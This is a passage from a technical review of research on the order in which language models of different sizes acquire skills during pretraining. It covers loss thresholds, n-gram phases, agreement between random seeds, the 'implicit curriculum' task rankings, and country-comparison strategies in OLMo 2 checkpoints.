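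Du and colleagues provide the best evidence for the clock. They trained their three models on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, about ten times as much text as OPT. By the usual rule, their largest run used about 1.5 times the compute of OPT-175B. On each of the twelve benchmarks, the checkpoints of all three sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss. The rank correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.996 on a trivia test to −0.80 on MMLU, a set of examination questions. (It is negative because scores rise as loss falls.)

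They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with a full learning-rate schedule, and these largely fell on the same curves. This eases the worry that mid-run checkpoints misrepresent what a finished model could do. The worry remains for mathematics, where Qi and colleagues found the largest discrepancy, because all 28 models scored close to chance on the word problems.

Eight of the benchmarks, which cover trivia, common sense, reading and pronouns, improved from the start. The other four are the examinations and word problems with a threshold near 2.2. All-or-nothing scoring might explain such a threshold, since a model could be getting closer to the right answer without yet choosing it. Du and colleagues checked this on the two examination benchmarks by measuring the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the threshold remained.

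This ordering holds at three sizes, but it is coarse. It puts eight benchmarks before four others and does not rank those four, because they all start to improve at about the same loss.

Du and colleagues also took losses and scores from the published charts of Meta's LLaMA models, which range from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Most points fell on a common curve, but in the first tenth of its training run, the largest model scored worse than smaller ones at the same loss. The researchers suspect that smoothing in the charts caused this, but they had no checkpoints to test this explanation.

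*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern for sharper transitions, in much smaller models that learn to recall and continue number sequences. Larger models acquired these abilities after fewer training examples than smaller ones, but at about the same loss. Every size first learned to continue a recalled sequence, at a loss slightly above 0.1, and then to resume it at the right point, at about 0.065. In one comparison, the smallest model made the second transition at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

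### When equal loss does not mean equal ability

All of these studies kept the training data fixed while changing the model size, and that seems essential. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared how the loss on one body of text relates to the loss on another and to performance on tasks. The pretraining data determined the relationship, while size, tokenizer and training settings had little effect. Even switching from a transformer, the standard design, to Mamba, a quite different architecture, made little difference.

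Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, show that changing only the text used to measure loss can change which models score better at a given loss. They re-examined models that an earlier project had trained on either C4 or RedPajama, two large collections of web text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two groups of models followed the same curve when the validation text was C4. When the validation text was computer code, the C4 models scored much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss with C4 as the validation text, and the C4 models did better with code.

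A loss threshold such as 2.2 may therefore not carry over from an open model to a frontier model trained on different data, even if researchers measure both models on the same text.

Lourie and colleagues also found that only 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fell, reversed direction or showed no clear trend. Such irregular curves make scores harder to extrapolate, but small and large models can still learn things in the same order if they all follow the same curve on each task.

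Their comparison of two separate projects is harder to dismiss. Three of the ten tasks that both projects used showed different trends, even with loss measured on the same text. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but improved steadily in the other, which used more answer choices. On a reading test called BoolQ, one project found no trend, probably because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Either discrepancy could make two studies report different learning orders without any difference in what the models learn.

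Several studies from 2026 found that equal loss can mean unequal ability even with the same data:

- *Nexus* (2026) changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The loss stayed nearly the same, but scores on later tasks improved.
- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with a setting of 0.1 reached a loss of 2.609. Settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave worse losses, 2.621 and 2.706, but noticeably better results after further training on particular tasks.
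- *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared a model of 64 wide layers with one of 256 narrow layers after 250 billion tokens. The wide, shallow model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks.

The depth result matters most for comparisons between sizes, because developers usually make larger models both deeper and wider. It also qualifies the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that architecture has little effect, since even a small effect can matter for skills that begin to improve at similar losses. The weight-decay models show that a model can be more capable than another even when its loss is 0.1 higher. A discrepancy that large is unlikely to make models learn to answer examination questions before they learn simple common sense, but it could easily reverse the order of examination questions and word problems, which both begin to improve near a loss of 2.2.

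Poor tuning can also distort comparisons with small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with many random combinations of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A badly tuned small model will need more tokens and compute to learn everything, and a researcher could mistake this delay for an effect of size. Measuring progress by loss should remove most of the delay, if equal loss means equal ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* assumes this, but only for models trained on the same data.

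### Loss figures from frontier models

Until November 2026, outsiders had little data for testing the loss clock on frontier models. That month Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own measurements and proposed perplexity as a common measure for all developers. OpenAI measured 13 base models (models before post-training), going back to GPT-3.5, on the same held-out part of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

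The earlier period is evidence against the idea that loss determines ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and attributes most of OpenAI's progress in those years to post-training and reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning.

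These comparisons illustrate the problem that reinforcement learning creates for the loss clock, but they don't refute the OPT result, which concerns pretrained models with a shared recipe. The measurements are also in doubt because, as Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the published figures may not correct for this, and the amount of held-out text was small.

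Since February 2026 the mismatch has been in the opposite direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two broad indexes of capability did not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. A model that gains a lot from writing out a long chain of reasoning could then outperform one that has a lower loss but gains less.

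*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to particular abilities, they leave out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. The lack of correspondence to particular abilities is the main obstacle to using the new figures to study the order in which models learn things. OpenAI's series has one point per model, so it doesn't show which skills a model learned on the way to its final loss.

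Developers could fill this gap, since they have both the checkpoints and smaller models to compare them with. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in response to Pachocki, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This suggests that the link between loss and overall ability is stable enough to be useful within one company's recipe, but it doesn't show whether models of different sizes learn individual skills in the same order. Testing that would require scores on the same tasks from checkpoints of a frontier run and of smaller models trained on the same data.

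## Comparisons across model families: word prediction and simple skills

Frontier developers use neither OPT's data nor its recipe, so a learning order is more useful to them if it holds when both change. Researchers test this by comparing models built by different groups. A shared recipe can't explain any match between these models' learning orders, but when the orders differ, it is hard to tell which of the models' many differences is responsible.

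### From word frequencies to longer contexts

The ordering with the widest support concerns the way models predict the next word. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model is little more than a table of counts. It estimates the probability of a word from the n − 1 words before it. For a 3-gram model, for example:

P(first | of the) = count("of the first") / count("of the")

If a body of text contains "of the" 1,000 times and "of the first" 30 times, the probability of "first" after "of the" is 3%. A 1-gram (unigram) model ignores context and gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency in the text. A 5-gram model uses the previous four words, and falls back on shorter sequences when the full five-word sequence never appears in the text.

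In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five models of 124 million parameters and examined the text they generated at different steps. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the output consisted of "the", commas and full stops. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the passages contained the phrase "of the first". The sampling method favoured likely words, which exaggerates this repetition. By 10,000 steps, the models mostly wrote coherent sentences. The models' predictions were closest to a unigram table at about step 1,000, and later to 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram tables, in that order.

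Michaelov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much wider set of models. They used the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a text collection called the Pile, and two sizes of GPT-2 that another group had trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They also trained 18 small models of their own on OpenWebText: six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models, which are modern recurrent networks. The analysis covers 1,418 checkpoints, most of which probably come from the 18 small models, since those have 1,314 checkpoints between them. The evidence about size comes almost entirely from Pythia.

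At each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues recorded the log-probability the model gave each of about 78,000 words, in sentences that none of the models had seen in training. They correlated these values with the log-probabilities from n-gram tables they built from the model's own training data. In both collections and all three architectures, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, then 2-grams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell.

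They then measured how much of a model's behaviour such simple statistics could account for by fitting a weighted sum of three quantities to the model's log-probabilities: the word's unigram log-probability, its 5-gram log-probability, and the similarity in meaning between the word and the words before it. At its best, the sum explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. This best fit comes early in training, when predictions are closest to bare word frequencies and the model has barely begun to use context. The fit then falls sharply but never drops below 50% again, even for the largest models.

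Larger models move further away from the early stages. They end up almost as close to the 5-gram table as smaller models, or slightly closer, but their correlation with the short n-grams drops much further. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models have too little capacity to stop relying on short sequences. Xia and colleagues saw a similar pattern in OPT, where larger models got further through a common series of changes.

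The timing is much less regular than the order. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases in fewer steps, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes was slower. The timing also varies when measured in tokens. The predictions of Chang and colleagues' models were closest to unigram frequencies after about 33 million tokens, while the smaller Pythia models took about half a billion. Batch size and the gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training probably account for some of the difference.

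No outsider has checked for these phases in a frontier run, but they are likely to occur there. They appear in models spanning almost three orders of magnitude in parameter count, and Michaelov and colleagues suspect that any system trained to predict the next word has to go through them. Their Mamba and RWKV models are weaker evidence, since these had at most 169 million parameters and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens. A frontier developer could settle the question using only the first few billion tokens of a run. The result would be little evidence about skills, however, because these phases end long before a model can translate or do arithmetic.

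### How much two runs of the same model differ

Work on grammar came closer to measuring skills. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* uses BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable, such as "Galileo had talked to Bell" and "This car had talked to Bell". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The pairs cover 67 kinds of contrast, and the researchers correlated one model's 67 accuracies with another's. For a 4-layer and a 12-layer GPT-2 at equal perplexity, the correlation was above 0.9. It was highest when the two models had the same average accuracy and fell as the gap in average accuracy widened. With fully trained models from other groups, the correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8. The largest GPT-2 was the least similar, even after the researchers retrained the small model on comparable data.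 These results hint that models agree less the more they differ, although the difference here is in performance.

To interpret a figure like 0.8, we need to know how well two runs of the same model agree. A random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data, so runs that differ only in seed show how much chance changes the result. To measure this, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models in *PolyPythias*. With the originals, there are ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

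Models trained from different seeds had similar average accuracy but often gave different answers to the same question. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Agreement reached about 0.7 near step 1,000, probably because all the models were then making the same mistakes, and settled at about 0.5. Two runs can therefore learn a task at the same time but get different questions right.

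At 410 million parameters, two of the ten runs also had loss spikes and sudden drops in accuracy. Above that size, Pythia has only one run per model, so we can't tell whether Pythia-12B is typical of its size. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds but had not released the intermediate checkpoints.

They also measured how easily a simple classifier could read grammatical and semantic information from the models' internal activations. The results over the course of training correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 across model sizes. This test is lenient because it pools all tasks and checkpoints, and any two sets of curves that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly. Size had a clearer effect on multiple-choice accuracy, which fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters, and fell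 most in the smallest models. A study of only those models would have found a late decline that the larger ones don't share.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same runs to measure how much predicted probabilities differed between seeds. The predictions converged until about step 256, when all the models were reproducing word frequencies. They diverged until about step 2,000, as each model began to use context in its own way, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started. If this trend with size continues, chance should matter less in a frontier run than in these models, but the largest model in the comparison had only 410 million parameters.

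Two other groups measured how similar the learning order was between seeds. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of a small GPT-2 on 181 megabytes of Wikipedia text and gave them 96 tests, mostly of grammar. They counted a test as learned when a model reached 90% of its own final accuracy. Over the 64 tests on which every copy ended up above chance, the average rank correlation between two copies was 0.74. Like children, 46 of the 48 copies learned subject-verb agreement first in simple sentences, then in questions, then in sentences with relative clauses. Chang and colleagues made a similar comparison for a million individual tokens in context, and the time at which a model learned each token correlated at 0.84 between seeds.

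Evanson and colleagues also found that 95% of the tests began to improve within the first 300 steps, including those that the models learned last. Skills may therefore emerge in order because the models learn them all at once at different speeds, rather than finishing one before starting the next.

### The implicit curriculum

Liu and colleagues studied the same question with a wider range of skills and much larger models. They propose that pretraining follows an "implicit curriculum", a stable order in which models learn simple skills before the skills built from them. To test this, they wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. In a simple task, the model might have to give the "-ing" form of a verb, the capital of a country or the French for "hello". A composite task chains two or three operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Each prompt includes a few examples, and the model's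 answer must match the correct one exactly.

The models came from four families: OLMo 2 at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters; OLMo 3 at 7 billion; Amber and Crystal at 7 billion; and Pythia at several sizes from 410 million to 12 billion.

The models first learned to copy and to answer simple questions of reference, such as who "she" is in a sentence. They then learned to change letters to upper or lower case, then to form plurals and "-ing" forms, and then to translate and do other tasks that require knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and other hard tasks came last, in a long tail. When a skill counted as learned at 80% accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

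Model families trained on very different data learned in similar orders. The orders for Amber and the code-heavy Crystal correlated at 0.87. OLMo 2 7B's order correlated more strongly with Crystal's (0.92) than with that of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 (0.80). In this set of models, similarity in order seems to depend more on model size than on developer.

The results for composite tasks were more mixed. In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted, the composite appeared no earlier than its components. Those 54 include ties, and a composite that a model never learns counts as coming after its components. In 19 cases the composite appeared before one component, and in three it appeared before both. All three involved giving a first letter, and the wording of the tasks could explain them. The component task starts from a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while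 the composites start from a single word, which may be easier. If so, the composite doesn't really contain the component.

The researchers also averaged each model's internal activations for each task at the point where the model was about to give a correct answer. Tasks with similar averages had similar learning curves, and the researchers could use these similarities to predict the learning curve of a composite task they had left out. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variance on average, depending on the model. Every prediction was based on other tasks in the same model, so the results don't show that a small model's curves can predict a large one's.

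### Agreement and the gap in size

If agreement falls as two models get further apart in size, an average of 0.81 among models of up to 13 billion parameters could overstate the agreement to expect with a frontier model. This can be checked because Liu and colleagues published the correlations for individual pairs, with one set for the 80% threshold and another for a 50% threshold.

| Pair | 80% threshold | 50% threshold |
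|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B and 13B | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| OLMo 2 1B and 7B | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| OLMo 2 1B and 13B | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-410M and OLMo 2 1B | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-410M and OLMo 2 13B | 0.64 | 0.60 |

At 80%, the OLMo 2 models follow the expected pattern exactly. At 50%, the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models agree slightly better than the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, although the first pair has a much larger size ratio.

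| Larger model divided by smaller | Mean ρ at 80% | Mean ρ at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | 0.88 (16 pairs) | 0.89 (16 pairs) |
| 2 to 10 | 0.79 (21 pairs) | 0.87 (12 pairs) |
| More than 10 | 0.73 (8 pairs) | 0.79 (8 pairs) |

(The 50% figures leave out Pythia-2.8B. Leaving it out of the 80% figures as well barely changes them.)

Agreement falls as the gap in size grows. At the 80% threshold it falls steadily, but at 50% it hardly changes until one model is more than ten times the size of the other. Seven of the eight pairs in the bottom row include either Pythia-410M or OLMo 2 13B, so a peculiarity of one of these models could produce much of the effect. Liu and colleagues note that the learning curves of OLMo 2 13B and Pythia-12B were less stable than the others. With only one run of each model, they could not separate instability from size. Running the same tasks on the ten 410-million-parameter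 seeds that van der Wal and colleagues released would at least show how much agreement to expect between models of the same size.

The comparison also stops well short of frontier scale. By the usual rule, OLMo 2 13B had used about 8 × 10²² operations after the trillion tokens that the study covers, about three orders of magnitude below 10²⁶. The models span only two orders of magnitude. Extending the decline in the table over that distance would be rash, particularly as some of the decline may come from how the researchers scored tasks that a model never learned.

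### Absolute and relative thresholds

The agreement depends heavily on using an absolute threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached half of its own best score, the average correlation dropped to 0.53, and at 80% of the best score it was 0.50. For Pythia-1.4B and OLMo 2 13B, the correlation is 0.72 at an absolute threshold of 50%. At half of the best score, it is 0.09, which is indistinguishable from no relationship.

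An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a small and a large model have the following accuracies on plurals and translation.

| Tokens | Small: plurals | Small: translation | Large: plurals | Large: translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 30% | 6% | 60% | 10% |
| 40 billion | 50% | 9% | 85% | 30% |
| 60 billion | 70% | 11% | 95% | 60% |
| 80 billion | 82% | 12% | 96% | 82% |
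| 100 billion | 90% | 12% | 96% | 90% |

With an absolute threshold of 80%, both models learn plurals first. The small model learns plurals at 80 billion tokens and never learns translation, while the large one learns plurals at 40 billion and translation at 80 billion. With a relative threshold of one half, the small model needs 6% on translation, which it reaches by 20 billion tokens, and 45% on plurals, which it reaches by 40 billion, so by this measure it learns translation first. The large model needs 48% on plurals and 45% on translation and still learns plurals first, so changing only the threshold makes the two models' orders differ.

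Liu and colleagues defend absolute thresholds because a weak model can pass a relative one without real competence. They argue that an absolute threshold above chance marks when the underlying computation starts to work, and that models share the order in which such computations become feasible. This is plausible, but a test score alone can't show when a computation has formed inside the model.

An absolute threshold marks when a skill becomes good enough to use. The resulting order is partly a ranking by difficulty, because every model passes hard tasks late or never. A relative threshold instead marks when a model does most of the learning it will ever do on a task. That could be more useful to a developer who wants to catch a trait while it is forming. But this threshold depends on where the model's score levels off, and therefore on the model's size and how long it is trained.

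Relative thresholds can still produce similar learning orders. The seed comparisons by Evanson and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both used them and found correlations of 0.74 and 0.84. The models in each comparison had the same size and data, so they levelled off at similar scores. Even across sizes, agreement among the three Pythia models in the appendix of Liu and colleagues was between 0.75 and 0.87 when the threshold was half of the best score. Agreement broke down mostly between families and among the OLMo 2 models.

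Part of the problem is that Liu and colleagues measured progress as a fraction of each model's best score, starting from zero. On a true-or-false task, where guessing gives 50%, a model whose best score is 90% passes the halfway mark at 45%, before it has learned anything. Chang and colleagues avoided this by measuring progress from chance to the model's best value. A fairer test of relative order would do the same and include only tasks that both models eventually learn. The published figures also include tasks that some models never learn, so they can't show whether models of different sizes differ in when they learn or only in how much they learn.

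### Few checkpoints, short tests and tasks never learned

With 91 tasks and only about 20 checkpoints per model, many tasks must tie in the order, especially at the start. The n-gram phases and much of the early learning of grammar happen within the first 20 billion tokens, which is roughly the interval between two of these checkpoints.

Some of the tests are also very short. Three of the logic tasks have only 12 questions each, with two possible answers per question. A model that guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least ten right, which passes the 80% threshold. If its guesses at each of 20 checkpoints were independent, it would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis but required a model to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row. The average correlation was 0.79, so lucky passes explain little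 of the agreement.

Tasks that a model never learns cause a subtler problem, because they all tie for last place, which can raise or lower the correlation. Suppose that two models both fail to learn the same 40 of the 91 tasks, and learn the other 51 in unrelated orders. The expected correlation is still about 0.81, because both models have the same 40 tasks in last place. We don't know how many tasks each pair of models left unlearned, but the number isn't trivial, since twelve of the composite tasks require spelling a word backwards and most models scored close to zero on these throughout training.

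The correlation can also understate agreement when one model learns far more tasks than the other. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) tested four versions of a 254-million-parameter model on tasks from this set, and only 17 of the tasks reached 80% in any version within 100 billion tokens. If a small model learned 17 of the 91 tasks and a large model learned 70, in the same order, the correlation would be only 0.68. That is close to the 0.64 between Pythia-410M and OLMo 2 13B, so missing tasks may account for part of the decline with size. They probably don't account for all of it, because the same pair agrees even less at the 50% threshold, where the small model should have fewer tasks missing.

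However, the average correlation over all pairs rises from 0.81 at the 80% threshold to 0.86 at 50%. Models leave fewer tasks unlearned at the lower threshold, so tasks that both models rank last because neither learned them can inflate the correlation less. Most of the agreement is therefore probably real. Reporting the correlation over only the tasks that both models learned, and the number of those tasks, would remove the doubt.

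### Form before meaning

A more recent comparison, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026), looks at one step in the order, from the form of words to their meaning. It covers Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. To test morphology, the forms that words take, the researchers gave each model about 30 openings such as "I love" and compared the probabilities it gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation, here "books." and "book."

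In Pythia, the probability of the correct word forms began to rise before 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. By the end of training, both Pythia and OLMo 3 favoured the correct form by a factor of 30 to 35. To track meaning, the researchers compared each word's internal representation with its representation at the model's final checkpoint. In Pythia, this similarity began to rise only after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after about 100 billion. OLMo 3 followed the same order on a longer timescale, with word forms levelling off between 10 and 100 billion tokens and representations at about 2 trillion. Its early checkpoints are too far apart to show when it began learning word forms.

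The order holds at every size tested, but meaning is measured by comparing representations with their final state, which may explain much of the delay. Representations can't settle until the weights stop changing much, and that depends on the learning-rate schedule. They settle about a third of the way through both Pythia's run (at 100 billion tokens) and OLMo 3's first stage (at 2 trillion). If models needed a fixed amount of text to learn what words mean, we wouldn't expect this point to move in proportion to the length of the run. Van der Wal and colleagues likewise found that the rate at which representations change roughly follows the learning rate.

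The small number of openings also makes odd results hard to interpret. After "Smiles indicate", the 410-million, 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models ranked "happiness" above "happy", but the 6.9-billion-parameter model did not. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues read this as a U-shaped effect of size, in which performance gets worse before it recovers. But the result comes from one sentence and one run per size, so it could just as well be chance.

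*CxMP* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it measures both form and meaning by test scores, not by closeness to the final checkpoint. It tracks OLMo 2 7B and 13B through training on BLiMP, which tests grammar, and on a new test of constructions, which are word patterns with their own meaning, such as "the more, the merrier". The models scored about 80% on grammar by 50 billion tokens and gained only one or two points after that, while their scores on the meaning of constructions kept improving. This supports the idea that models learn form before meaning at these sizes.

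The four small models that Cheng and colleagues trained show a similar separation. Their BLiMP scores reached about 80% within 10 to 25 billion tokens and then levelled off, while their average on the 17 tasks from the implicit curriculum kept rising throughout training. The models differed only in what they were trained on before ordinary text. The one that started with formal logic took 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text to pass 80% on the 17 tasks than the one that started from random weights. Its final average was 87.4%, compared with 80.3% for a version that started with sequences of nested brackets, although both had a final perplexity of 11.074.

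## Small controlled experiments checked against larger runs

Experiments like Cheng and colleagues' can isolate the cause of a difference in learning, which comparisons between released model families can't. But they require training models from scratch, which is cheap only at small sizes. Some researchers therefore change the training data of small models to see which stages of learning appear, disappear or move, then check whether the same stages occur in the same order in a larger public run.

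*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to study how models learn to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. Its smallest models have 163 million parameters and took about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations to train, by the usual rule for estimating training compute. The largest, OLMo 2 32B, took about 10²⁴. The check therefore spans more than five orders of magnitude of compute, but frontier runs use two or three orders of magnitude more than OLMo 2 32B.

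### Three ways to pick the larger country

Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but the name "France" appears about three times as often in OLMo 2's training text. A model asked which country is larger could pick the more common name, pick whichever country comes first (or last) in the question, or compare the areas.

| Strategy | "France and Brazil" | "Brazil and France" |
|---|---|---|
| More common name | France | France |
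| First position | France | Brazil |
| Larger area | Brazil | Brazil |

One question can't distinguish all three strategies, so Chan and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders. Accuracy alone isn't enough either, because countries with more common names tend to be larger (correlation 0.62 on logarithmic scales), and a model that knows nothing about area can therefore still get well over half the answers right.

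To separate the strategies, the researchers fitted a logistic regression at each checkpoint. It predicts the model's choice, whether or not that choice is correct:

P(model picks A) = σ(b + w₁ · log(c_A/c_B) + w₂ · log(v_A/v_B))

Here A is the country named first and B the one named second. For each country, c is the number of times its name has appeared in training so far and v is its true area. σ is the S-shaped function from the first section. The constant b represents the effect of position, and is positive if the model favours the first name and negative if it favours the second. The researchers then removed one term at a time, refitted the regression, and measured how many percentage points its accuracy in predicting the model's choices fell. They treat the strategy whose removal caused the largest fall as dominant at that checkpoint.

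The position term seems to measure position. In one test, the 32-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two people was born more recently. Removing the term lowered the score by 32.7 points. For 72.5% of the pairs, the model picked whichever name came second, in both orders.

The other two terms, frequency and area, are harder to interpret because they are correlated. When the researchers remove one, the other can partly replace it, so the method probably understates both. A strategy can also be dominant by a tiny margin, because the one with the largest loss gets the label even if that loss is a fraction of a point.

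### Changing the data at 163 million parameters

Chan and colleagues trained their small models for two passes over about a billion tokens, mostly natural text from OLMo 2's training data. Models this small don't learn to compare countries from natural text alone, so they mixed in sentences that name two countries and state which is larger. They varied the share of these sentences and trained three models with different random seeds for each share.

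| Share of task data | Task tokens per pass | After the frequency stage | Correct strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Position, until the end | Never |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | Position, until the end | Never |
| 0.1% | 1 million | Position, for a shorter time | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | 10 million | No position stage | Within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency stage was almost identical in all four settings. It peaked at step 200, the first checkpoint after training began, and faded by step 1,000, or about 260 million tokens. The amount of task data determined which stages followed. With 1% task data, the models went straight from frequency to the correct strategy, or used position too briefly for it to dominate.

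To test whether the models had memorized the answer for each pair of countries, the researchers repeated the 1% setting but withheld a fifth of the pairs from training. The correct strategy emerged about as strongly on the withheld pairs, which rules out memorizing pairs. But a model could still have learned a ranking of countries without learning their areas, because the added sentences don't give any areas. OLMo 2 had to learn from ordinary text, so the final stage may use different mechanisms in the small and large models.

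Chan and colleagues also changed how often each country appeared. Natural text has a roughly Zipfian distribution, in which a few names are very common and most are rare. In the ordinary mixture, the most common country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the rarest. They reduced that ratio to 11 by choosing different documents and balancing the added sentences. The frequency stage nearly disappeared, and the correct strategy emerged earlier and more strongly. They found the same pattern when the question was which country had the larger economy. With people's birth years, the balance of the added sentences mattered more, possibly because most people's names are rare in natural text.

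The frequency stage is weaker partly by construction, since a model can hardly favour the more common country when all are about equally common. The faster learning of the correct strategy is more informative, but choosing documents to even out the names also changes the mix of topics, and the researchers could not separate the two effects.

### The same stages in OLMo 2

Chan and colleagues then applied the regression to 26 checkpoints from each of four OLMo 2 models, with no added task data. On country area, all four models relied on frequency before position. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models kept relying on position until the end of the main pretraining phase. The 13-billion-parameter model began to use the correct strategy at about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model at about 400 billion.

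The published accuracies show how misleading test scores alone would have been.

| Tokens seen | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 62.3% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 56.4% |
| About 100 billion | 52.3% | 50.8% | 57.3% | 61.3% |
| About 400 billion | 50.5% | 64.2% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| About 1 trillion | 45.9% | 62.3% | 68.2% | 79.8% |
| End (4 to 5 trillion) | 60.9% | 64.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% |

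The 13-billion-parameter model scored almost the same at 9 billion tokens, when it relied on frequency, as at 1 trillion, when it was starting to use the correct strategy. A study that counted the skill as learned at 65% accuracy would have dated it to the first checkpoint. Accuracy dipped in between, as we would expect if the model relied on position, because that strategy gets exactly half the answers right when every pair appears in both orders. The 1-billion-parameter model fell as low as 44%, which none of the three strategies would produce, so they don't fully describe its behaviour.

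The two larger models switched to the correct strategy at similar points on two of the three clocks from the first section, compute and loss. By the usual rule, both had used about 8 × 10²² operations. But the 7-billion-parameter model passed that amount about halfway through its run and never switched. Loss fits the results better. The loss formula gives about 2.05 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 2.04 for the 32-billion-parameter model when they switched, and about 2.05 for the 7-billion-parameter model at the end of its run. The smallest model finishes at about 2.23. The 7-billion-parameter model's training may therefore have ended just before it would have switched. Chan and colleagues suggest instead that it lacks the capacity to learn the task. The formula is too rough, and the accuracies too noisy, to decide between these explanations, but training the 7-billion-parameter model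 for longer could.

Because the smaller models seldom learned these tasks, the researchers used only the 32-billion-parameter model for a wider test. They gave it nine comparisons, including the populations of US states, the release years of films and the endowments of universities, and asked for both the larger and the smaller item in each, making 18 variants. At the earliest checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, the model's answers depended mainly on how common the names were in 15 variants, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item. The more common name is usually wrong in those nine, so the model was not showing early signs of the right knowledge.

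When more than one strategy became dominant during training, they mostly appeared in the order frequency, position, then correct value. Even this model did not master every task. At 1 trillion tokens, it correctly identified the more recently founded of two universities in both orderings for only 34.6% of pairs, and was wrong in both orderings for 30.4%.

The first checkpoints could have come too late to show the whole frequency stage, so Chan and colleagues retrained the 1-billion-parameter model from scratch for 1,000 steps, or roughly the first 3 billion tokens, and tested it every 200 steps. Frequency dominated throughout on seven of the nine tasks. On the other two, box-office takings and state populations, the correct value dominated by 0.2 to 5.4 points. The researchers attribute this to noise, because the fully trained model does poorly on both.

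The order of the stages carried over to the larger runs better than their timing did. In the 163-million-parameter models, the frequency stage had faded by 260 million tokens, but it was still dominant at about 3 billion tokens in the retrained model and at 9 billion in the largest one. All three points fall near step 1,000, so larger batches may explain much of the difference.

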